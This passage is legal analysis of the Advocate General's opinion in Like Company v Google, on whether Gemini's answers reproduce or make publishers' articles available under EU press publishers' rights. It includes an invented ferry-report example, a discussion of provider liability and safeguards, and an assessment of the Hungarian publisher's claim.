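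The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority acted sooner, ordering Google in June 2026 to let publishers opt out of AI results in search. It did not have to prove an abuse first because in October 2025 it had designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows it to impose rules of conduct. The designation covered AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. The order lets publishers in the British market keep their content out of AI Overviews, which Google-Extended does not, but it does not bind Google in Hungary.

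## Third alleged act: repeating the article in the answer

A publisher that leaves its site open to Google's crawlers can usually object to Gemini's use of an article only if the answer follows the article too closely. Szpunar therefore asks whether the answer is "in itself" a reproduction, separately from any copies Google's systems make while fetching the page. Publishers can document this act more easily than the other alleged acts, because anyone can save an answer and compare it with the article.

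According to the EU Court of Justice's press release on the opinion, an answer may report the facts in an article but may not reuse the article's form of expression so recognisably that a user no longer needs to open the original.

Under this test, a plain summary that tells readers everything they wanted to know is lawful, even if the publisher loses a visit. A recognisable phrase also seems lawful if the reader still needs the article. In Rzeczpospolita's *Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE* (2026), Norbert Nowotnik leaves out the part about expression and writes that an AI provider infringes if its answer becomes a substitute for reading the article. Under that version, many summaries that Szpunar considers lawful would also infringe.

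### Form of expression without originality

Copyright protects the parts of a text that reflect the author's creativity. The Court of Justice applied this to news in its first *Infopaq* judgment (2009). Infopaq, the Danish company that searched newspapers for clients' keywords, stored each keyword with the five words on either side, eleven words in all. The Court held that copyright does not cover single words, but that an author can be creative in choosing, ordering and combining them. An eleven-word extract can therefore be a partial reproduction if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation.

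Article 15 has no originality requirement, so "form of expression" has to mean something wider there than in copyright law. It clearly includes the wording, probably the order in which an article recounts events, and perhaps the details it emphasises. A report of a council meeting may be too formulaic for copyright, but a publisher still paid someone to write and edit it, and Szpunar considers that the Article 15 right exists to protect that investment.

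However, the right protects an article's form, while much of the cost of news goes into finding things out, for example by sitting through a trial or reading a company's accounts. Anyone may repeat the resulting facts. Writing them up may take half an hour, so the right often protects the cheaper part of the work. Similarly, a record producer's right covers the recording and not the melody, whatever the producer spent on finding the song. Because the right protects form rather than investment, a court cannot decide whether an answer infringes by asking how much the article cost.

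Bonadio and Guadamuz, with four co-authors, argue that the publishers' right should not cover text that copyright does not protect, including articles generated by AI, because publishers could otherwise regain control over material that anyone may use. The directive gives this view some support, since it defines a press publication as consisting mainly of "literary works" and bars publishers from invoking the right against works whose protection has expired.

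The legislative history counts against the view that a passage must be original to be protected. In 2018 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, proposed letting each state exclude insubstantial parts of a publication from protection, using originality, length or both as the test. The final directive kept only the length test, which excludes individual words and very short extracts. If a passage also had to be original, much of that exclusion would be unnecessary.

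### Why facts stay free

The rule that anyone may use facts is much older than the press publishers' right. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, does not protect "news of the day" or facts that are mere items of press information.

The EU legislature could have protected fresh news with a rule against unfair competition, but it did not include one in the directive. The US Supreme Court applied such a rule in *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), upholding an order against a news agency that took a rival's reports from bulletin boards and early newspaper editions and sold them to its own customers. Copyright did not cover the facts in the reports, but the Court treated taking them while they still had commercial value as unfair competition between the agencies. A similar EU rule would help publishers against chatbots far more than Article 15 does,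 but it would also restrict newspapers, which routinely follow up one another's stories.

A date or a price is easy to separate from the form in which it is reported, but facts in an interview are harder to separate. If a minister promises in a newspaper interview to resign, her promise is a fact. But the newspaper arranged the interview, chose the questions and edited the replies. A chatbot that repeated most of the interview would therefore be reusing the publication's form of expression, even though the minister supplied many of the words. A single quotation in a news report is closer to a fact, especially if other reporters heard it too.

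### Paraphrase and recognisability

According to Rijo, Szpunar's opinion is that paraphrase alone does not take an answer outside the law. This makes practical sense, because a language model can replace every phrase in an article with a near-synonym using very little computation. If that were enough to avoid infringement, a chatbot could deliver the whole article sentence by sentence, and the right would stop only cruder copying, which a provider can easily avoid.

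In principle, it also doesn't matter that the model composes its text by predicting words, because the test compares the answer with the article. Quintais, who helped draft the European Copyright Society's comment, makes this point about the opinion in *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026).

Paraphrase still raises a legal difficulty because neither the InfoSoc Directive nor Article 15 has an equivalent to authors' right under the Berne Convention to authorise adaptations. The Court of Justice observed this about the Directive in *Allposters* (2015). A paraphrase therefore has to be close enough to the article to count as a copy of it, not just a new text based on it.

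The Court has used recognisability to draw such a line before. *Pelham* (2019) concerned two seconds of rhythm that a German producer had taken from a Kraftwerk recording and looped under a new song. Szpunar, who was also the Advocate General in that case, thought any such sampling needed the record producer's permission. The Court held instead that even a very short sample is in principle a reproduction, but not if an artist uses it in a new work in a modified form that is unrecognisable to the ear. It reasoned that such use does not interfere with the record producer's chance of a satisfactory return on its investment.

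Szpunar then extended the idea to copyright in his 2025 opinion in *Mio/konektra*, two disputes about furniture. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *AG Szpunar's opinion in Mio/konektra* (2025) reports that he combined *Infopaq*'s rule that copying a small original part is enough with *Pelham*'s requirement that the part be recognisable. It also reports that he rejected the test of overall impression, which belongs to design law, and thought courts should not raise it in copyright cases. Bonadio and Guadamuz read the Court's later judgment as adopting recognisability for copyright works generally.

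In furniture cases, a court can first identify the creative elements of a chair or table and then look for them in the other product. Under Article 15, the court has no such elements to start from, because the publisher does not have to show that anything in the article is creative. A judge who asks only whether the answer feels like the article would be using a test close to the "overall impression" test that Szpunar rejected for copyright. It would be safer to require particular similarities, such as distinctive wording, an unusual sequence or the same small scenes, and to disregard those that follow from the facts.

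Sentences that any outlet would write should carry little weight in deciding whether an article is recognisable in the answer. "The road remains closed because of flooding" cannot be recognised as coming from one particular article, even if the chatbot took it from one. News agency reports cause a related problem, because dozens of sites may publish the same text. An answer can then be recognisable as the agency's report but not as any one site's version. Records of which page the chatbot fetched could show where the wording came from, but a stock phrase would still not be distinctive.

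It also matters who has to recognise the article in the answer. A lawyer comparing the two texts will find more similarities than someone who read the article last week. An ordinary reader of the article seems a better standard, because the right protects a publisher's readership. A court would still need to compare the texts closely to avoid relying on a vague resemblance.

### When the reader no longer needs the article

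Under *Pelham*, a song that contains two recognisable seconds of Kraftwerk can infringe even if nobody would play it instead of the original. Szpunar's test for chatbot answers is more demanding in this respect, because the reuse must go so far that the user no longer needs the article.

*CV-Online Latvia* (2021) is a closer parallel. It concerned a search engine that indexed another company's database of job advertisements and linked to them. EU law gives database makers a right that also rewards investment. The Court held, broadly in line with Szpunar's advice, that the maker can object only if the use threatens its chance of recovering that investment. A chatbot answer that makes it unnecessary to read an article poses that kind of threat to a site funded by advertising, whereas a borrowed phrase that leads readers to the site may even help it.

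For ordinary news, though, the condition does not narrow the right much. Most people read a report about a closed road to learn when it will reopen. Once an answer gives them all the facts, they no longer need the report, even if the answer doesn't copy its style. Infringement then depends almost entirely on recognisability. The condition narrows the right more for columns, reviews and long features. People also read these for the writing, so a summary of a funny restaurant review, for example, rarely replaces the review.

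Courts will also have to decide whose need counts. The press release refers to the user who reads the answer. If that individual's need were decisive, one sentence copied from a long article could satisfy the condition for someone who wants only the date a road reopens, but not for someone who wants to know more. It would be more predictable to ask whether the answer could replace the article for its usual readers.

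### Very short extracts

The exclusion of very short extracts comes before the recognisability test, so the publisher has no claim if an answer takes only a few words, however recognisable they are. According to the directive's recitals, such use "may not undermine the investments" of publishers. The exclusion therefore has a similar purpose to the condition about the reader's need, but it depends on how much the service takes rather than on the effect.

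In 2015, an arbitration board at the German patent office suggested a limit of seven words, not counting the user's search terms, under an earlier German press right with a similar exclusion. Such a limit works for the snippets under a search result but is little help with a paraphrase, which may contain no matching run of words. A provider could argue that a paraphrased answer needs no permission because it contains no extract longer than three or four words. Szpunar's view of paraphrase implies that this argument fails if the answer as a whole follows the article closely enough.

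Long quotations create the opposite problem. Suppose an answer copies sixty words from a thousand-word article, but most readers would still want to read the rest. Sixty words are hard to call "very short", so copying them appears to require the publisher's permission under Article 15. But if infringement also requires that readers no longer need the original, the quotation would be allowed, and the judges would have created a wider exclusion than the one the legislature wrote.

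They could avoid this by judging word-for-word passages by their length, and only paraphrases by the condition about the reader's need. That would fit the directive better and give providers a clearer rule. The press release does not make this distinction.

### Three answers about a broken ferry

An invented example shows how the parts work together. Suppose a local news site publishes this six-sentence report about a ferry in the fictional town of Alsórév:

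> The Alsórév ferry abandoned its first crossing at 6.40 a.m. on Tuesday, eleven minutes after setting off. A floating tree trunk had bent one of its two propellers, and the captain turned back with 23 cars on board. On the quay, a baker watched 400 bread rolls go cold in his van while his customers across the water waited for breakfast. "I can see their chimneys, and I can't reach them," he said. The operator expects a new propeller on Thursday and will refund Tuesday's tickets. Until then, the shortest route to the other side is a 70-kilometre drive around the lake.

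The site has no paywall and does not block crawlers. A user asks a chatbot what happened to the ferry, and the chatbot fetches the report. It might answer with the bare facts:

A tree trunk damaged one of the ferry's propellers on Tuesday morning, so it is out of service. A replacement should arrive on Thursday. Passengers can get refunds for Tuesday, and drivers can take the road around the lake, which is about 70 kilometres long.

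It might instead retell the report closely:

> The Alsórév ferry stopped running at 6.40 on Tuesday, eleven minutes into the day's first trip. Driftwood had damaged a propeller, so the captain turned back with 23 cars aboard. A baker waited at the dock with 400 rolls cooling in his van while people on the far shore went without breakfast. He said he could see their chimneys but could not reach them. A new propeller should arrive on Thursday. In the meantime, getting to the other side means driving 70 kilometres around the lake. Tuesday's passengers will receive refunds.

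Or it might quote part of it:

> A tree trunk damaged the Alsórév ferry's propeller on Tuesday. The local news site described the scene: "On the quay, a baker watched 400 bread rolls go cold in his van while his customers across the water waited for breakfast." Its article has more details.

The likely results under Szpunar's test are:

| Answer | Recognisable form of expression? | Do most readers still need the report? | Reproduction? |
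|---|---|---|---|
| Bare facts | No | No | No |
| Close retelling | Probably | No | Probably |
| Partial quotation | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The bare answer is the safest for the provider, although it leaves most readers with no reason to visit the site. It keeps the report's order, from the accident to the repair to the detour. But someone working from the operator's announcement would probably choose the same order, so the order is not evidence of where the answer came from.

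The retelling never matches the report for more than three words in a row, so a court that looked only for copied phrases would find nothing. The retelling resembles the report in its sequence, the baker's scene and the wry ending. The baker, his rolls and his remark about the chimneys are also facts, and Google could reply that anyone may report them. The publisher's better argument is that the answer took the whole set of facts, in the same order and with the same emphasis, when the user had only asked about a ferry. Whether that argument succeeds depends on whether "form of expression" includes the selection and arrangement of facts. If it covers only wording, the retelling might be permitted.

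A retelling without the baker would be harder to judge, and two courts could easily disagree about it. The retelling would still open with the ferry failing after eleven minutes and end with the road around the lake, but most of the rest would be information that any account of the accident needs.

The partial quotation copies 23 of the report's 101 words exactly, and anyone would recognise them. Most readers would still want to read the report, because the answer omits when the ferry will run again. The answer therefore seems lawful under the test as the press release describes it, but it may not be under the wording of Article 15, since 23 words is much longer than a typical headline.

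The quotation exception might not apply either. In *Pelham*, the Court required a quotation to enter into some kind of dialogue with the quoted work, but this answer uses the baker's scene only as decoration.

### Publishers' objection that facts can replace an article

Publishers can fairly complain that the bare answer harms them as much as the retelling. The site sent a reporter to the quay and earns its money from visits, but the chatbot can give most visitors what they came for without its operator owing the site anything. Szpunar himself records the publishers' fear that such summaries threaten their revenue and "ultimately, their viability".

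A contributor to Verfassungsblog argued in July 2025 that the legally correct answers in this case expose a serious policy gap, because Europe has no coherent way of paying rightsholders appropriately. The contributor called on European legislators to act immediately.

Szpunar's legal reply is that the publishers' right was never meant to give them a monopoly on the news. This is convincing because the directive's recitals expressly leave facts free, and a court that made providers pay for facts would be changing what the legislature decided. The *Meta* judgment also makes it hard for a member state to protect facts through its own law, since a provider needs no authorisation to report facts it obtained lawfully.

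On the economic question, Szpunar replies that publishers can bargain over access, but Schrepel doubts this. Experts quoted by Rzeczpospolita are closer to Szpunar's view, and expect chatbot developers' need for fresh news to lead them to sign licences.

However, the test could weaken demand for licences. To avoid infringement, a provider can instruct its model to give short, factual answers without scenes, jokes or distinctive phrases. These answers would be lawful but would still keep readers away from the publisher's site. Publishers might therefore earn nothing extra, even though their writing would have some protection.

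### The argument that only word-for-word copying counts

Google's side worries, by contrast, that the test would treat ordinary summaries as copies. Before the opinion was published, Bonadio and Guadamuz, whose study Google funded, argued that the right should cover only text that a service repeats word for word. They compare it with the rights of performers and record producers, which protect a particular performance or recording but not others that resemble it. A band that replays a Kraftwerk rhythm on its own instruments does not infringe the record producer's right, however similar the result sounds. By the same logic, a chatbot that tells the story in new words would not infringe the publisher's right.

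They add that any wider reading would stop people from expressing the same facts differently. In their view, an answer made of predicted language and hallucination can infringe only if it repeats the publication word for word.

The comparison with recordings is their best argument, but it does not fit retrieval very well. A band that replays a rhythm makes new sounds without using the recording, whereas a chatbot that fetches an article has the text in its input and transforms it. That resembles distorting a sample at least as much as replaying a rhythm, and under *Pelham* a modified sample can still infringe the record producer's right if listeners recognise it. A recording also has a physical sound that exists apart from the tune, while a news article is only text, so its wording and structure are harder to separate.

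Szpunar answers the concern about facts by excluding them from the right. Anyone may still write about the ferry, and so may a chatbot, as the bare answer shows. But he would not let the provider follow one publication's account so closely that reading it becomes unnecessary. The remaining danger is that a cautious provider, uncertain where the limit lies, might refuse to summarise articles at all, including in ways that the test allows.

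Bonadio and Guadamuz also accept that a new narration might infringe the original author's copyright, even if it doesn't infringe the publisher's right. A close retelling could then be unlawful on either account, but on theirs the journalist, or whoever owns the journalist's copyright, would have to sue. Like Company claims no copyright, so this difference would decide its case.

They support proposals to pay journalists and publishers through collective management or new legislation, but object to using the reproduction right for that purpose. These proposals could compensate a publisher even for a bare summary, which Szpunar's test cannot do, but they would require a political decision that the EU has not made.

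The European Copyright Society was more cautious before the opinion. Quintais notes that it proposed no comparable test of recognisability or substitution and urged the Court to stay within the limits of the publishers' right. The ferry example partly supports that caution, because the hardest questions concern small differences in wording and structure. With only one documented answer before them, the judges could endorse the distinction between facts and expression and leave national courts to assess those differences.

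## Fourth alleged act: making articles available to the public, and who is responsible

Like Company also accuses Google of making its articles available to the public. A single answer that closely retells an article is probably not enough to prove this. It may be a reproduction, but the making-available right concerns access by the public, and Gemini generates each answer for one user.

According to the EU Court of Justice's press release, Szpunar considers that a chatbot generally infringes this right when an article's form of expression is "systematically" recognisable in the chatbot's answers to users who ask about the article. The resemblance must be as close as the one required for reproduction, so that the user no longer needs the original.

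A publisher has good reasons to prove making available as well as reproduction. The exemption for temporary copies and the TDM exception limit only the reproduction right, so Google could not use either to defend making an article available. Under *Football Dataco*, the location of Google's servers also matters less than it does for reproduction.

### Why one user is not a public

A chatbot's answer, unlike an article on an open website, does not exist until somebody asks for it. Only that person sees it, and the next person to ask the same question may get different words.

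The Court of Justice takes "public" to mean an indeterminate and fairly large number of potential recipients. In *SCF* (2012), it held that a dentist in Turin who played music in his practice was not communicating it to the public, partly because he had few patients at a time. A single chatbot user is an even smaller audience.

But the right would be of little use against on-demand services if courts counted only the people who access a work at the same time. *Tom Kabinet* (2019) concerned a Dutch website that sold second-hand e-books to members of its reading club, which anyone could join. The Court held that the site communicated the books to the public, and took into account how many people could obtain the same book one after another. A very large number of people can also use Gemini, and each of them could ask about the same article.

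The comparison works only if those people receive the same protected material, as Tom Kabinet's customers did when they all got the same book. If only one chatbot answer in fifty retells an article closely, a reader who wants the article cannot count on getting it, and so hardly has access to it at a time of their choosing. That is a good reason to require a pattern of close retellings. A chatbot that gives nearly everyone who asks a recognisable version of the article is much closer to a second website carrying it.

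Before the opinion, the IPKat's *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025) took the broader view that operating a chatbot probably engages both rights if the content is protected and the publisher has shown that the answer derives from it. Szpunar's approach makes the second right harder to infringe than the first.

His approach has a weakness when many people ask about the same story. Suppose half a million people ask a chatbot why a minister resigned, and 2% of the answers closely retell one newspaper's report. Ten thousand people then receive the retelling, more than read many local papers, yet 2% is hard to call systematic. The newspaper could still sue over the individual reproductions, but it would first have to find them.

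### Access, technical means and a new public

Szpunar asks whether the chatbot makes the press publication accessible to a public, and then whether it uses "specific technical means" or addresses a new public. These conditions come from the Court's earlier case-law on the internet and broadcasting.

Users must get access to the publication itself, so an answer that gives only the facts it reports does not qualify. In *Svensson* (2014), a case brought by Swedish journalists against a company that linked to their newspaper articles, the Court held that clickable links give users access to the linked works. Gemini's source links would also meet this condition, but Article 15 exempts hyperlinks.

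The journalists lost because the links reached no new public. Their newspaper had put the articles on the open web, where every internet user could already read them. Google makes the same argument about Gemini's answers.

Publishers can cite *Renckhoff* (2018) in reply. A pupil in Germany downloaded a photograph of Córdoba from a travel website for a presentation, and the school posted the presentation on its own site. Anyone could already have seen the photograph on the travel website, but the Court found that the school's posting reached a new public, because the photographer had agreed only to its display to that website's users. The Court also reasoned that the school's copy would stay online even if he had the original removed, whereas a link to the original would stop working.

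A chatbot's answer falls between the link and the school's copy. Like the copy, it gives people the material without a visit to the original site. But if a publisher deletes an article, a system that fetches pages live can no longer retell it, so the publisher keeps some of the control that mattered in *Renckhoff*. That control would be weaker if the system used a stored copy, which may remain for days after the deletion. *Renckhoff* still seems the closer precedent, since a publisher that depends on advertising puts articles online for people who visit its site.

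The alternative condition, specific technical means, applies when someone transmits a work by a different technology from the original one. In *ITV Broadcasting* (2013), a company streamed British television channels over the internet to people who could lawfully watch the same programmes on their televisions. The Court held that the streaming needed its own authorisation, whether or not it reached a new public. The Court has treated links and framing as using the same technical means as the original website, and a generated answer also reaches the user over the internet. A publisher could still argue that generating an answer is a different technology from displaying a web page, but a new public looks like the safer basis for its claim.

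The publisher's claim is easier to establish for paywalled articles. Under *Svensson*, a link that bypasses a restriction to subscribers reaches a new public, and the same reasoning should cover a chatbot that closely retells a subscriber-only article to everyone. Szpunar's rule is not limited to paywalled articles, which implies that making a site freely accessible does not generally defeat the publisher's claim.

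### What "systematically" would take to prove

A court could take "systematically" to mean that the service gives recognisable answers nearly every time, more often than not, or as a regular result of how it works rather than by occasional accident. The last reading suits a chatbot best, because a chatbot's wording varies even when its design regularly leads to close retelling. A court would still need some idea of how often close retelling happens.

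Take the invented report about the Alsórév ferry. The site that published it could put four prompts to the chatbot, fifty times each, in a new conversation every time and with web search switched on. It could then ask several readers of the original report, who do not know which prompt produced which answer, to mark those that retell it so closely that they would not need to open it. The results might be:

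| Prompt | Answers | Recognisable retellings |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the Alsórév ferry? | 50 | 4 |
| When will the ferry run again? | 50 | 0 |
| Tell me the whole story of the ferry breakdown | 50 | 16 |
| Summarise the local news site's article about the ferry | 50 | 40 |

Sixty of the 200 answers, or 30%, are recognisable retellings, but that figure depends on the site's choice of prompts. If 60% of real users asked the first question, 30% the second, 8% the third and 2% the last, about 9% of the answers they received would be retellings. Among people who ask for the article by name, the rate would be 80%.

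Google would presumably argue that a publisher cannot create a pattern by typing prompts that hardly anyone uses. The publisher has a good answer: making available depends on whether people can get the material, not on how many do. On that reasoning, a chatbot that reliably retells an article to anyone who asks for it makes the article available, and the rarity of such requests matters more for compensation. But Szpunar's rule refers to users' queries about the publication, which could also include queries from people who only want to know about the ferry. A court should probably look separately at how often the chatbot retells the article when asked for it and how often it does so across all queries about the publication.

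Small tests can overstate or understate how often a chatbot produces a recognisable retelling. If the true rate were 5%, a publisher could still get one on its first attempt, while twenty attempts would produce none about 36% of the time. The results also apply only to the version of the chatbot tested, because providers replace their models and change the instructions they give them.

The publisher must also show that the answers came from its article. The IPKat points out that neither copyright nor the press publishers' right stops someone from independently creating a similar text. A source link in the answer is useful evidence, but it may not be enough if the answer links to several sites. A better test would be to block the chatbot's access to the page and repeat the prompts. If the baker and his cold rolls then disappear from the answers, the chatbot was very probably taking them from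 that page.

### Whose act it is

The user writes the prompt and the model generates the text, so Google can argue that it merely supplies a tool. The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in *VCAST* (2017). VCAST let customers choose Italian television programmes, picked up the broadcasts with its own antennas and recorded them in the customers' online storage. The company said its customers were making private copies. The Court held that VCAST needed the broadcasters' consent because it supplied the programmes as well as recording them. Similarly, a user who asks Gemini about the news chooses a subject, and Google's systems find the article.

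The Munich court in *GEMA v OpenAI* also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in its chatbot's answers, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the models, and the users had entered only simple prompts. The court added that the answers both reproduced the lyrics and made them available to the public.

Szpunar would limit providers' responsibility for infringing answers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he would hold a provider responsible if using press publications this way is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter that use credibly and effectively.

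It makes more sense to ask whether infringing use is inherent in the business model than whether retrieving articles is. If retrieval were enough, almost every chatbot that answers questions about the news would qualify, and measures against infringing answers would make no difference. A service that advertises full retellings of newspaper columns would meet the stricter condition, as would one built to get past paywalls. Schrepel notes that Szpunar sees chatbots that circumvent access restrictions as threatening publishers while adding little value (point 234). The provider of a general-purpose chatbot that sometimes follows an article too closely would be responsible only if it had failed to take appropriate measures.

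### The comparison with YouTube

The requirement of credible and effective measures closely follows the wording of *YouTube and Cyando* (2021). That judgment concerned a music producer's claim over recordings that users had uploaded to YouTube and a publisher's claim over books on a file-sharing service. The Court held that a platform does not itself communicate its users' illegal uploads to the public unless it does more to give the public access to them than merely provide the platform.

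A platform does so, for example, if it knows of a specific illegal upload and fails to remove it promptly, or if it knows or ought to know that users generally share protected content illegally and fails to take the measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator. A business model that encourages illegal sharing can be evidence that the platform knowingly promotes it. Szpunar's condition about business models is similar.

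If courts also asked whether chatbot providers generally knew of the risk, Google would find it hard to deny that they did, because its lawyer made a concession about repeated text at the hearing, according to Courthouse News.

The comparison is too favourable to Google, however. YouTube's users chose and uploaded the videos, whereas Google's systems fetch the article and generate the answer. A platform receives thousands of files that it has never examined, which is a good reason not to make it automatically responsible for them, but that reason is weaker for text that the company's own software produces. A stricter rule, under which the provider is always responsible for answers it grounds in articles, would also be easier to apply.

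One argument for Szpunar's rule is that Google does not choose the words of each answer and cannot predict all of them. Without the rule, a careful provider could be liable for one unusually close retelling among millions of answers. But the rule may also leave a publisher with nobody to sue over an isolated lapse, because the user who only asked about a ferry is hardly to blame.

In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, not a platform, under a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that the platform label would have given OpenAI a liability shield, and that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves, not "the part that talks". The shield for hosting services covers information that users provide, so it would fit a chatbot's own answers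 poorly even with the platform label. The designation does not decide who is responsible for copying in those answers.

### What appropriate measures could be

The simplest measure is to instruct the model to report the facts briefly and in its own order. A provider could also check each answer against the article before showing it. That check should be easier than matching uploads against a large library of protected works, as YouTube does, because the relevant article is already in the model's input.

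In the ferry example, though, a filter that looks only for copied words would stop the partial quotation, which may be lawful, and miss the close retelling, which probably infringes. A second language model could compare the answer's structure and details with the article's, but this would add some delay and expense. The model would also block some lawful answers, because any two short accounts of the same accident resemble each other.

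Providers could let publishers report answers, and could then stop using the articles concerned. This helps less with news than with music, because most readers have lost interest in a news story by the time the provider handles the complaint. In 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the *YouTube* judgment and held that purely reactive measures, which help rightholders find or report infringing uploads, are not enough. If courts took the same view of chatbots, a complaint form would not be enough on its own.

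Google argues that it has no general duty to check the pages its search results lead to. EU law restricts general monitoring duties for services that transmit or store other people's information. An output filter, however, checks answers that the provider's own model has generated, so Google's argument has little force against requiring one.

The measures also affect the two rights differently. If a publisher proves that a chatbot's answers systematically follow an article too closely, whatever measures the provider took have evidently failed to prevent this. The condition matters more for isolated reproductions, where a provider can show that its safeguards usually work.

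Hetzscholdt's *In Like Company v Google, Advocate General Szpunar argues that AI training* (2026) contains an analysis written by ChatGPT-6 that criticises the opinion for leaving gaps on evidence and provider accountability. The accountability criticism is fair, because a provider cannot tell from "appropriate", "credibly" and "effectively" how many bad answers it may still produce. Schrepel reports that Szpunar thinks Google seems to have suitable measures in place, but that remark does not give other providers a standard either. However, the Court was no more precise in *YouTube*, and a detailed list of safeguards would soon be out of date.

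### Who holds the evidence

Providers hold most of the evidence that a publisher needs under this approach. Only Google knows how many people asked about an article, which pages its systems fetched for them and what its filters blocked. Publishers can test the chatbot, but they cannot see the answers it gives other people.

Publishers are still better placed here than with training, because two hundred saved answers would give a court a much firmer basis for ordering Google to disclose its records than a suspicion about training data. But a publisher that begins testing in 2026 will learn little about the answers Bard gave users in 2023 unless Google or someone else saved them.

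In November 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give the *New York Times* and other claimants 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. European courts usually order much narrower disclosure, but a random sample of answers that drew on one publisher's site would be far smaller than that and would largely show whether there was a pattern.

The Digital Services Act is a more limited answer. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) explains that once the Commission has designated a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the service must undergo annual independent audits, by auditors the company selects, and open internal data to vetted researchers. Researchers could use this access to study how chatbots affect the press, but it is not a procedure for publishers to collect evidence for a lawsuit.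 The designation discussed in the article concerns ChatGPT, not Gemini.

Courts could reduce the remaining imbalance by dividing the burden of proof. A publisher would have to show answers in which its articles are recognisable and a plausible pattern of such answers. The provider would then have to explain its safeguards and how well they work. That seems reasonable, because a publisher cannot see the provider's filters and so cannot prove that one is missing. Without this division, Szpunar's condition would give providers a reason to disclose as little as possible about their safeguards.

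## Whether Like Company's own claim meets the tests

Like Company's claim probably does not meet the tests on the evidence so far. Szpunar ends his analysis with "brief guidance" on the Hungarian lawsuit, and that guidance favours Google. Rijo reports that, in Szpunar's view, the publisher's one example does not appear to meet the test for infringement. In Schrepel's paraphrase of point 238, Google also seems to have put appropriate measures in place.

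Szpunar's guidance comes after point 235 in an opinion of about 240 points, so it can only be a few paragraphs long. It is also tentative, rightly, because the Hungarian court decides the facts. That court could accept all of his legal tests and still disagree with him about the dolphin answer or Google's safeguards.

### Training and access

The training allegation fails at the first step for lack of evidence. It might fail even with better evidence, because Szpunar does not regard training as an online use.

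Like Company's claim looks almost as weak under the access test. Balatonkornyeke.hu had no paywall and probably did not block Google's crawler, so Google probably had nothing to circumvent. Like Company accepts that it let search engines display its content, and Google uses the same bots for search and for the chatbot. Google's argument about implied consent also makes sense only if the site was open to those bots.

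It is less clear whether the publisher reserved its rights in some other way. The Court of Justice of the European Union mentions no reservation in its press release on the opinion. The site could have included one in its terms of use or, from late September 2023, in robots.txt through a Google-Extended entry. This should be easy to check, because the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine often keeps old copies of both.

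A reservation would help Like Company only a little, because Google could still rely on the exemption for temporary copies. It would also not affect whether the answer itself was a reproduction.

### The wording of the answer

Like Company describes the copying as extensive. According to the PAP report in Nasz Dziennik, it alleges that Gemini's summary contained fragments of the article. Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*, a law firm's note on the reference, says the company alleges that the chatbot reproduced and summarised "substantial portions" of its content. The details Rijo reports from the answer do not support such a strong description.

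A court could test the allegation by sorting the answer's statements into those already in the prompt, those found only in the article and those found in neither. Only the second group can support the claim, and in Rijo's account the detail about the pool comes closest to belonging to it.

The article's most distinctive element was the singer's remark that he had cherished this dream for more than twenty years. Rijo does not list it among the contents of Gemini's answer. Even if the answer included it, the remark is a fact, so the court would have to ask whether Gemini reported it in the same way as the article. The answer's structure does not help the publisher either. In Rijo's account, the answer moves from the pool to the critics, and that order cannot have come from the article because it mentioned no critics.

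However, Google overstates one part of its defence. It stresses that most of the answer was invented, but adding false material to a copied passage does not make the copying lawful. The American judge Learned Hand similarly wrote in a 1936 copyright case that a plagiarist cannot excuse himself by showing how much of his work he did not copy. If three sentences of the answer followed the article closely, the imaginary pool would not excuse them. Stephenson Harwood also reports Google's argument that any resemblance is incidental or the result of hallucination. Hallucination is a poor explanation for any close match in wording, though it explains well why the rest of the answer differs from the article.

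The Hungarian court's phrase "partially identical" could describe either a sentence taken from the article or merely the names that both texts had to contain, and only the full texts can show which.

The invented details also make the answer a poor substitute, since a reader would still need the article to find out what Kozsó had said. A court could instead focus on whether the reader believes the answer, since the site loses a visit when the reader does. Like Company would still have to show that the answer reused the article's form of expression.

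### A single answer and Google's safeguards

One answer cannot show that an article's form of expression is systematically recognisable. Guadamuz's later experiment, which he reported on TechnoLlama, does not help the publisher prove a pattern either, because he saw no direct copying.

If the dolphin answer is not a reproduction, the Hungarian court does not have to decide who would be responsible for one, so Szpunar's remark about Google's measures matters little for that answer. The remark becomes important if Like Company produces better examples, because Google could then admit that some answers came too close to an article and still argue that it had adequate safeguards.

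The Hungarian judges should be careful about relying on it, because its weight depends on when Google introduced the measures. Google-Extended, if it is one of them, did not exist for the first three and a half months of the claim period, nearly a third of it. A filter that Google added in 2025 would not be evidence of what Bard did in 2023.

A provider can prevent its chatbot from copying articles and still fail to prevent it from making things up, so the invented pool is not in itself evidence against Google's safeguards. Strict rules against using an article's wording might even make some errors more likely, since a model that has to rephrase everything has more chances to change the meaning.

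The evidence on each test stands as follows:

| Test | What Like Company has shown | What the Advocate General says | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Only an allegation | Nothing indicates that Google used the articles, and training is not an online use | Evidence that Google trained a Gemini model on the articles |
| Unlawful access | A free site that admitted search engines | Circumventing a paywall or another effective barrier can infringe | A barrier that Google circumvented |
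| Recognisable answer | One answer, with details absent from the article | The example does not appear to meet the test | Passages that follow the article's form of expression |
| Making available | The same answer | The form of expression must be systematically recognisable | A pattern across many answers |
| Responsibility | That Google provides the chatbot | Google seems to have put appropriate measures in place | Which measures applied during the claim period and how well they worked |

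### The harm a false summary does

The prompt was a question about what balatonkornyeke.hu had reported, so trusting readers would conclude that the site had described a 25-metre pool and objections from environmental critics. If they later learned that no such plan existed, they might blame the site. Its journalists might also have to answer complaints about a story they never published.

Such errors have been common. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and in 76% of Gemini's, largely because of poor sourcing. Newer models may do better, but Bard in 2023 predated the assistants in the study.

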